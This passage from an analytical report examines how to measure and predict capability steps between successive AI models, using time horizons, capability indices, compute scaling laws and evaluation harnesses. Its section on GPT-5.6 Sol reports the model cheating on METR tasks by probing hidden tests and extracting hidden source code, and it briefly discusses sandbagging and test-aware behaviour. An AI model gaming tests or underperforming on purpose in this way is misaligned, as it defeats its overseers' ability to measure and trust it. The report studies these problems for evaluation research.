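METR's published horizons partly avoid this problem. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and found that METR's horizons matched these abilities almost perfectly after rescaling (R<sup>2</sup> = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The straight-line fit uses results from the whole suite, so the flat stretch has little effect on it. METR's doublings therefore seem to work fairly well as steps in ability on these tasks, but their values in minutes are inaccurate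 in the flat range. Correcting the minutes would restore their natural meaning but make the steps unequal.

Recent models have horizons well above 30 minutes, where the curve is closer to straight. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the curve to stay that way for tasks longer than those in the suite. Work that takes people months usually involves collaboration, which METR's tasks leave out. METR also notes that an AI able to do everything people can might have an infinite horizon. Its last improvement would then count as infinitely many doublings, even if the gain in ability was modest. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same improvement.

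### Near the top of the suite

A suite can measure a horizon well only if it has plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR's enlarged suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in a progress report the following month. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

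Near the limit, the estimated horizon depends heavily on how the curve fits easier tasks. METR showed this by altering the results of Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, or by 0.4 doublings. With no failures on very short tasks, the program could fit a steeper curve, which fell to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

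METR made a correction in March 2026 for a related reason. Its curve-fitting program had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, or 0.3 doublings, and affected earlier models less. The January table predates this change. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20 percent and GPT-5's didn't change, the step between them would shrink from 0.6 doublings to less than 0.3.

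Other reasonable curves lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. METR says that nearly all these results stay within its intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. The version that best predicted held-out results gives every model the same slope, so a step has the same number of doublings at 50 and 80 percent. Using that version would remove one source of disagreement.

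The November update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, which should raise the longest time horizon that can be measured. However, longer tasks are more expensive to time, so METR will probably have to estimate how long many of them take.

### Converting the index into a horizon

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts time horizons fairly well. They took the models that also had a METR horizon, fitted a line to about 60 percent of them and used the rest to check it. With the horizon in minutes, the result is

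horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The relation has an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. One unit of C corresponds to 3.69/ln 2, or about 5.3, doublings of the time horizon, so one doubling is about 0.19 units, or 4.5 ECI points. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is 0.56 units, or about three doublings.

Applying the formula to models in METR's January table tests how well it works for single steps. The test is inexact because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to earlier METR data and the two sources may have run the models on different settings.

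| Model | C | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 101 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index implies 5.6 doublings and METR measured 5.9. The measures agree much less on shorter steps. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the index implies 0.2 doublings and METR measured 0.75. From Opus 4 to GPT-5, the index implies 2.1 and METR measured 1.1.

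The formula is even less certain beyond the models used to fit it. GPT-6 Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 on the ECI converts to almost four doublings, which would mean a horizon of 40 to 50 hours. The enlarged suite had no tasks long enough to check this, and Naam's criticism also applies to extrapolations from ECI scores.

The agreement between the index and the horizon is some evidence for both, since the index predicts horizons better than most single benchmarks do. But both are calculated from many of the same models, and a high correlation is easy to get when those models are improving rapidly. Both also use similar tasks, many of them programming tasks and most scored automatically. If reinforcement learning improves models more on such tasks than on other work, both measures will overstate the size of the same steps and still agree.

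The agreement between the two measures also does not show that either scale has equal units, since both could stretch the same part of the range. Tasks that require judgment, such as designing a useful evaluation, would provide a more independent check because results on them can differ from both measures.

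## Predicting the size of a step before training

A capability index or a time horizon can describe a scaling step only once the new model exists. A developer that wants to limit its next step has to choose the limit earlier, when all it controls is what goes into the model. An input measure is useful for this if the developer can predict results from inputs. The argument that it can has three premises and a conclusion:

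1. A developer chooses a model's training compute in advance.
2. Training compute predicts the model's loss.
3. Loss predicts the model's abilities.
4. Limiting the growth of compute therefore limits the gain in ability.

Heim and Koessler rely on a similar chain of reasoning when they defend compute thresholds. Limiting steps requires more precise reasoning, because the developer has to know how much ability a given increase in compute will add.

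### Choosing compute in advance

Developers plan the compute for a large run, but they can change the plan. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning for 200 steps and then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute for that stage. A limit has to cover extensions like this as well as the planned run.

A limit on step size also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Reinforcement learning researchers often count the hours that chips run instead of the operations they perform. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared two existing ways of organizing the work. One left chips idle less, so each chip-hour trained the model further. If the limit were in chip-hours, a developer that adopted this technique could take a larger step. Lu (2026),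 in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that compute in a scaling law should mean the model's own arithmetic, separate from how efficiently the hardware delivers it. A limit on steps would need to define compute the same way.

### From compute to loss

The link between compute and loss is the best-tested part of the argument. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss followed a power law in training compute C:

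loss ∝ C<sup>−0.050</sup>

A fourfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 4<sup>−0.050</sup>, or 0.93, a cut of about 7 percent. A tenfold increase cuts it by about 11 percent. The law applies only if the developer divides the compute well between parameters and data, and Kaplan and colleagues misjudged the best division. They advised making models about 5.4 times as large for every tenfold increase in compute, which leaves little compute for more data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they had extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which made large models trained on little data look better than they were.

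Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected this advice with a formula that treats parameters (N) and training tokens (D) separately:

loss = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate this work, reports that the original experiments used more than 400 models with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters. The original team's main result was that developers should increase parameters and data at the same rate. The formula is usually named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

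Under this formula, two runs with the same compute can end at different losses. Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Suppose such a model's limited size adds 0.15 to its loss, its limited data adds 0.05, and both exponents are 0.3. Doubling both parameters and data quadruples compute and lowers the loss by 0.038. Quadrupling the data alone uses the same compute but lowers the loss by only 0.017.

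Forecasts of loss can be very good when the method is held fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained the same way with about 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate. Outsiders can't check this in detail, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute and gave no figure for the error.

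In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters to within 0.7 percent, using experiments that took 300 times less compute than the final run. By Kaplan and colleagues' law, a fourfold increase in compute would change the loss by about ten times that much. The prediction errors were often much larger when Gadre and colleagues trained models on English web text and measured loss on code.

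Long extrapolations can also go wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits the original runs well when all of them are included in the fit. When fitted only to the smaller runs, the formula predicted larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widened, up to 50-fold. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions whose slopes can differ from one range to another. A fourfold extrapolation is much shorter than those tested in the paper, which is a reason for confidence about small steps.

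### From loss to abilities

Abilities are harder to predict than loss. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with about 1,000 times less compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

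To make these forecasts, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate. Testers can estimate that average only if small models sometimes succeed, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. This seriously limits the method's use in safety testing, because developers most need warning of abilities that their earlier models lack. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, performance had fallen as model size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

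Ganguli and others (2022) had also reported abilities that changed unpredictably with scale. Scoring rules that give no credit for partly correct answers explain some of these surprises, but smoother scoring doesn't remove the whole problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for where predictability is lost. For five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated how closely the models' scores on each question followed their training compute.

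Schaeffer and colleagues found that on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability a model gave to the correct answer followed compute closely, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other listed answers, only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

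A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to particular wrong answers as well as to the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 percent and the most likely wrong answer 1 percent, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 3 and 4 percent, so it is better at predicting the correct answer but chooses the wrong one. The Brier score, a smoother measure that gives credit for being nearly right, did little to help because it also depends on the wrong answers.

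Schaeffer and colleagues studied models that are small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and looked at questions one at a time. Averages are easier to forecast, though they can hide a jump in one dangerous ability. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error on a group of tasks using 20 times less compute, to within 0.05 percent for one model and 3.6 percent for another. They needed more compute to forecast task results than to forecast loss.

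Small models may show no sign of some abilities that appear in larger ones. Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that pretraining loss predicts task performance, but that performance on some tasks begins to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold. Until then, a developer has no trend to extrapolate. A 7 percent cut in loss could take a model across such a threshold, and a developer who forecast the loss accurately wouldn't know this in advance without already knowing where the threshold was.

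### Predicting reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss doesn't cover what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so researchers have tried to predict success rates directly from the compute spent at this stage. Khatri and colleagues used an S-shaped curve for the share of the possible gain that a model has achieved:

share of gain = 1 / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C<sub>mid</sub> is the amount that achieves half the gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, which is close to one of their estimates for their own recipe, a run that stops at C<sub>mid</sub> achieves 50 percent of the gain. A run four times as long achieves 94 percent, and one 16 times as long achieves 99.6 percent. The first fourfold step adds 44 percentage points and the second adds less than 6. The same limit on the growth of reinforcement learning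 compute would therefore allow very different gains depending on where the developer started.

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A fit to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the model's success rate up to 100,000 chip-hours. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling, the highest success rate the model would reach. This is impressive, but the prediction relied on data from the first half of the same run, so a developer couldn't make it before training starts.

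A small change in method could matter much more than that margin of error. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with greater numerical precision, and the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. When combined with their other improvements, the change made little difference to the same model, although it did help a larger one. A count of chip-hours wouldn't have revealed the jump in the ceiling, and someone who had seen it would have wrongly expected the change to matter as much in the combined recipe.

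They also made their forecasts on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Results on a separate mathematics competition generally improved alongside results on these problems. But in runs that processed fewer problems at a time, results on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the predicted success rate kept rising.

Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on a wider range of abilities. They trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and coding. They then fitted two curves to the first 200 steps: the S-shaped curve, which levels off, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which does not. Both explained over 99 percent of the variation on average. When training continued to step 350, the mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed model leveled off. The quality of the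 early fit was therefore no guide to which curve would forecast better, even over less than a doubling of compute.

Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning. Reinforcement learning on one subject can also improve or worsen other abilities. When Qwen and Google's Gemma were trained on the same mathematics problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

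Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly shifts a model toward strategies that earned rewards in training, which helps on tasks where those strategies work and hurts on others. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training and found that the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. If they are right, predicting how reinforcement learning will affect a dangerous ability requires knowing what the developer trained on as well as how much compute it used.

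### What a fourfold step should add

For a pretrained model, Ho and colleagues' estimates can turn a planned increase in compute into a predicted gain. When the method stays the same, multiplying compute by K raises the capability score by k × ln K, where k is the slope estimated from Meta's LLaMA families. The conversion to time horizons then gives

factor by which the horizon grows = exp(3.69 × k × ln K) = K<sup>3.69k</sup>.

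For a fourfold step, ln K is 1.386, and the results are:

| Slope k | Gain in index units | Gain in ECI points | Horizon grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 0.17 | 4.0 | 1.85 |
| 0.168 (mean) | 0.23 | 5.6 | 2.36 |
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 0.28 | 6.7 | 2.78 |

If a model has a horizon of one hour, its successor should therefore have a horizon between about 1 hour 50 minutes and 2 hours 50 minutes. At the mean slope, the gain equals about five months of progress at the frontier's average pace. Uncertainty in k matters less for this prediction than for converting capability scores to effective compute, because the prediction multiplies by k instead of dividing by it.

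The forecast also assumes that the score keeps rising in a straight line with the logarithm of compute at scales well beyond the LLaMA models. It assumes that the relation between the index and the horizon holds for a single step, although that relation overpredicted the step from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5 by a full doubling. It assumes that testers use the same prompts, tools and inference compute for both models. Above all, it assumes that the developer trains the new model by the same method as the old one, including the same kind of post-training.

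Even if the gain in general capability is exactly as predicted, its effect on a benchmark depends on the old model's score. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a gain of 0.23 units raises a score from 40 percent to 63 percent, but from 1 percent only to 2.5 percent. A few noisy results near 1 percent are little help in predicting when the steep rise will come. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen that found benchmark results hard to forecast from the flat part of the curve.

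### When the method changes

A forecast from compute alone can fail badly. OpenAI's o3 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, so at the mean slope it should have gained at most 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18 units, over GPT-4. It gained 0.91 units, five times as much, because OpenAI had moved to reasoning models by then.

A developer could try to correct for this by adding an allowance for better methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. At the central estimate, the allowance for the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3 is 0.6 units, which raises the prediction to almost 0.8. That is much closer to the actual gain, but Ho and colleagues made their estimate after o3 came out.

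The allowance also changes what a limit on compute achieves. If a developer limits itself to a fourfold increase in compute and releases its next model after nine months, better methods would add about 0.22 units, nearly as much as the 0.23 from the additional compute, and the horizon would grow about 5.4-fold instead of 2.4-fold. To keep the whole step to 0.23 units, the developer would have to leave compute almost unchanged.

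A better approach is to train a series of small models with the new method before the large run. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 worked this way. The developer can use the series to estimate the new method's advantage and its slope. The series takes little compute compared with the large run if the small models use thousands of times less. But it can't measure abilities that small models lack, and the ranking of methods can change with scale. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement learning methods that looked better on small budgets were worse on large ones. They could often detect this early by fitting the whole curve instead of comparing scores at one point.

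The argument for measuring a step by inputs therefore holds only in a limited form. If the method and the data stay much the same, a limit on compute probably limits the average gain from pretraining. It protects much less against a jump in a particular ability, and hardly at all against a change of method.

### Forecasting from past results

Supporters of output measures can reply that a developer can forecast from the trend in past results instead of from compute. That trend already includes the usual contribution of better methods. The frontier's average pace is 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Over nine months, that interval gives a gain of 0.34 to 0.50 units, though a single model can easily fall outside this range because the interval describes only the average pace.

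This kind of forecast was also too low when reasoning models arrived. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of frontier models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it through the following year. Actual scores were higher, though the researchers call the error slight. They started the forecast just before the first reasoning models as a worst case, so a forecast from a typical date would probably have done better.

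A small error in a long-run trend can still be large compared with a cautious step. A forecast that extended the pace from before the April 2024 acceleration for a year after it would have been 0.34 units too low, more than a fourfold increase in compute should add. The September forecast probably did better because it included several months of the faster pace.

Forecasting from results requires no assumptions about how progress happens, and outsiders can do it with public scores. But it doesn't show a developer how to control the size of its next step. The trend describes the best models from all companies over time, so one company can't use it to estimate how much smaller its next step would be if it halved the compute or kept its old training method. Waiting longer between models doesn't make the step smaller if the developer keeps improving its methods in the meantime.

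### Measuring during the run

A developer can also test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, instead of relying on a long-range forecast. A checkpoint already reflects the new method and data, so testing it can reveal results that the developer would not have predicted from compute or the past trend. The developer can also use the test to make a short forecast of the rest of the run. Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the loss after much longer training, and Khatri and colleagues' fits do the same for success rates in reinforcement learning.

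The protection depends on how the developer spaces the tests. If it tests at every fourfold increase in compute and the run ends at one of those points, the previous test took place when the run had used only a quarter of its compute. In a 15-day run, that is on the fourth day, and about 11 days pass before the next test. Testing at every doubling moves the last intermediate test to the halfway point. At the mean slope, this reduces the expected gain between tests from 0.23 to 0.12 units, and the growth in the horizon from a factor of about 2.4 to about 1.5.

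More frequent tests cost more, since a hundredfold increase in compute contains six full doublings but only three full fourfold steps. If the tests take weeks, the developer must either leave expensive chips idle or keep training, in which case the model may be well past the tested level when the results arrive. Tests of a pretraining checkpoint may also miss abilities that the finished model will have after post-training.

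Checkpoint tests can't replace a limit chosen in advance, because they begin only after the developer has committed to a run and partly trained a possibly dangerous model. They let the developer stop early if it has decided beforehand which result would make it stop, and it can use the forecast from compute to decide this. If the model was forecast to gain 0.12 units by the next doubling and instead gains 0.3, the method has probably changed more than the developer realized, and the developer can no longer use the original forecast to predict the size of the rest of the step.

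## How elicitation and gaming change the measured step

Whether a developer tests a checkpoint or a finished model, it measures a step by subtracting one test result from another. The size of the step therefore depends on how testers treated both models. Suppose a team gives two imaginary models the same test, first with a plain prompt and then with good tools and plenty of time to reason:

| | Plain prompt | Tools and long reasoning |
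|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% |
| New model | 50% | 85% |

The step is 10 points if both models get the plain prompt and 25 points if both get the tools. If only the new model gets the tools, the team reports a step of 45 points. If only the old model gets them, the new model seems to be 10 points worse.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe this kind of error by adding terms to a formula from psychological testing. In simplified form,

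score = ability + effect of elicitation + random error.

The elicitation effect includes the effects of the prompt's wording, the settings and the surrounding context. Repeating the test averages out random error but not this effect, which shifts scores systematically. Using the same set-up for both models removes the effect from the step only if the set-up helps both equally. In the example, the tools help the new model more, adding 35 points to its score and 20 to the old model's.

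Safety training can distort the measured step in a similar way. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compares several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1, on questions about dangerous chemistry. Both answered about 70 to 75 percent correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. If refusals counted as failures, GPT-4o would score about 36 percent and o1 about 9. The step from GPT-4o to o1 would then look like a large loss of knowledge, even though that knowledge was almost unchanged. Testing a version without the safety training avoids the problem, but companies usually keep such versions private.

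### Stronger without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates how much elicitation can improve a model after pretraining. It reviews techniques such as teaching a model to use a browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it choose among many candidate answers. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, although some techniques multiplied the compute needed for each answer by a hundred or more.

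One of these techniques uses a verifier, a copy of the model that learns to estimate whether a solution is correct. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each math word problem, and the verifier picked one. This method did better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Training the verifier took about 0.05 percent of the small model's original training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute as writing a single solution.

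At the mean slope for Ho and colleagues' index, a fivefold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. This gain equals about half a year of progress at the frontier and is slightly more than a fourfold increase would add. The comparison favors narrow techniques, because a calculator helps only with arithmetic while more pretraining helps with a wide range of tasks.

The estimates are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers that may have used favorable benchmarks. For one model that was trained on scientific papers and answered by majority vote, they estimated a gain of 6 on grade-school problems and 1.2 million on much harder ones. They took such implausible figures as a sign that their scaling formula didn't fit. Their advice for safety testing, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is to use the best techniques available and treat the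 result as a lower bound, because someone may find better techniques later.

Reasoning models have made this advice more important. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that more inference compute can often improve them. Gringras and Salahshoor cite 2024 work by METR on agentic tasks, which a model carries out through a series of actions. On some of these tasks, changing the elicitation made a much bigger difference than changing the model version. Yet when Gringras and Salahshoor audited full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21 percent disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much of the difference between two papers' results comes from the models.

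### Why a half-trained model looks weak

Testing checkpoints shortens the gap between tests, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run can score well below what its training already makes possible. One reason is the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model's weights. Developers usually lower it toward the end of a run, which lets the model settle. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier checkpoints may perform below their potential, making comparisons unfair, so they trained more than 100 small models, each with a complete schedule, and studied only the final versions. Training a separate frontier model for each test would be far too expensive, but a developer could copy a checkpoint and continue training the copy at a lower learning rate before testing it.

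An unfinished model may also have had little practice at following instructions. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), each checkpoint received a short round of fine-tuning on the same data before testing. The score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 36 percent after general pretraining to 74 percent after the next stage, called mid-training. The developers acknowledge that some of the rise may come from extra fine-tuning, because the last checkpoint went through the fine-tuning data three times and the earlier ones only twice.

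Even identical fine-tuning may suit some checkpoints better than others. *No Second Run* (2026) measures a model's "learning aptitude", based partly on how many points it gains for each tenfold increase in post-training data. Suppose that after 1,000 examples checkpoint A scores 30 and a later checkpoint B scores 28, but A gains 10 points per tenfold increase and B gains 16. After 100,000 examples, A reaches 50 and B reaches 60. The step from A to B is therefore a loss of 2 points when measured after 1,000 examples and a gain of 10 when measured after 100,000. *No Second Run* also uses the best score from several test protocols, because any single protocol may underestimate the model.

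*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested models as agents before any post-training. Their ranking stayed the same after the models received the same light fine-tuning. This is evidence that early tests can show which model is stronger, but not by how much.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the non-profit ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how much the harness can affect a leading model's score. Players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and the score compares a model's efficiency with human players'.

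OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8 percent. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Without retraining the model, OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarizes older material. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

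ARC Prize used both approaches on GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed, in this case retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published both sets of results on the day Astra launched:

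| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so the gain didn't come from spending more.

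The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra depends on which scores one compares. With the Standard harness for both models, Sol scores 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7, a step of about 55 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, had compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9. That gives 92 points, of which 37 come from using a different harness for Astra. Using OpenAI's 38.3 percent for Sol gives about 62 points, but Sol's score then comes from the public games and Astra's from hidden ones, and Astra's 99.9 percent also saturates the test.

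OpenAI recommends testing with the same settings as its own products, because these best match real-world use. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standardized set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The standardized set-up is better for measuring how much the model itself has changed, while provider-specific settings are better for measuring what people can do with it, which a safety test needs to cover.

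Small steps are meant to keep each new system close to a tested one, so the step that matters for safety is the gap between the strongest abilities testers have seen in the old model and the strongest they can bring out in the new one. The 92-point comparison is misleading because people had already used Sol with retained reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If they had seen Sol only in the Standard harness, the comparison would be roughly right. A developer that finds a better harness should therefore test the old model with it too, to learn how much of the next step comes from the harness and how much from the new model.

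### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem for METR's time horizon by cheating on tasks. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

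The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Doublings since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.7 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 4.3 |
| Success | over 270 hours | – | over 6.2 |

The last column uses METR's January figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5. At METR's estimate of 131 days per doubling, the step from GPT-5 to Sol equals about 7 months, 19 months or more than 2 years of progress, depending on which figure for Sol is used. METR published its report on Sol less than 11 months after GPT-5 came out. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, so by that figure Sol was not a step beyond an existing model.

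No way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting them as failures underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although breaking into a test environment is also an ability that matters for safety. Leaving them out makes the model look too strong if it cheats most on tasks it can't do. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval spans almost ten doublings.

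METR considers none of the three figures robust, and the two larger ones are beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The trend is weak evidence about a single step because it can't show whether a particular model departs from it.

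METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If testers reworded the tasks to discourage a new model from cheating, they would have to retest the old model with the same wording. A model may also deliberately score below its ability. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that results may not represent real use if a model recognizes a test and changes its behavior as a result.

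### Practice, leaks and favorable runs

A developer that has promised to take small steps benefits if the old model looks strong and the new one looks weak. It could make the step look smaller, without reporting any false scores, by spending months improving the old model's harness and a few days on the new one's.

A developer can also raise a score by training on tasks like those in the test. *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes this problem. Suppose two models are equally capable in general, but the newer one was trained on thousands of problems in the test's format and scores 15 points higher. It may be better at such problems, but the higher score is weak evidence that it is better at other work. Testers could reduce the effect by giving both models the same training on such problems before the test, much as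 the developers of *ZGCM-1* did with their checkpoints.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked for contamination by comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check is practical for a small set of written tasks but much harder for pretraining data, which may include years of public discussion about a benchmark. It also doesn't rule out training on tasks that are merely similar.

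Even with a clean test, a developer can choose which results to publish. According to TNW, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. If the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 3.1. If the developer published a single run for the old model, the measured step will be too large by the same amount on average. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves.

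Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. One was the FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which OpenAI changed from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. Not every change favored Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, while companies are still finalizing the configuration and grading. He suggested requiring companies to say what changed when they revise a published figure.

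### When the test is wrong

Scores can mislead even when nobody is gaming them. SWE-bench Verified gives a model descriptions of 500 real software problems and checks its fixes with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

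For its audit, OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. For the same reason, the audit probably missed many tests that let wrong fixes pass.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without cheating, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6 percent. That is 2.7 points above the best score at the time, 80.9 percent, so even a very large step in coding ability would look small.

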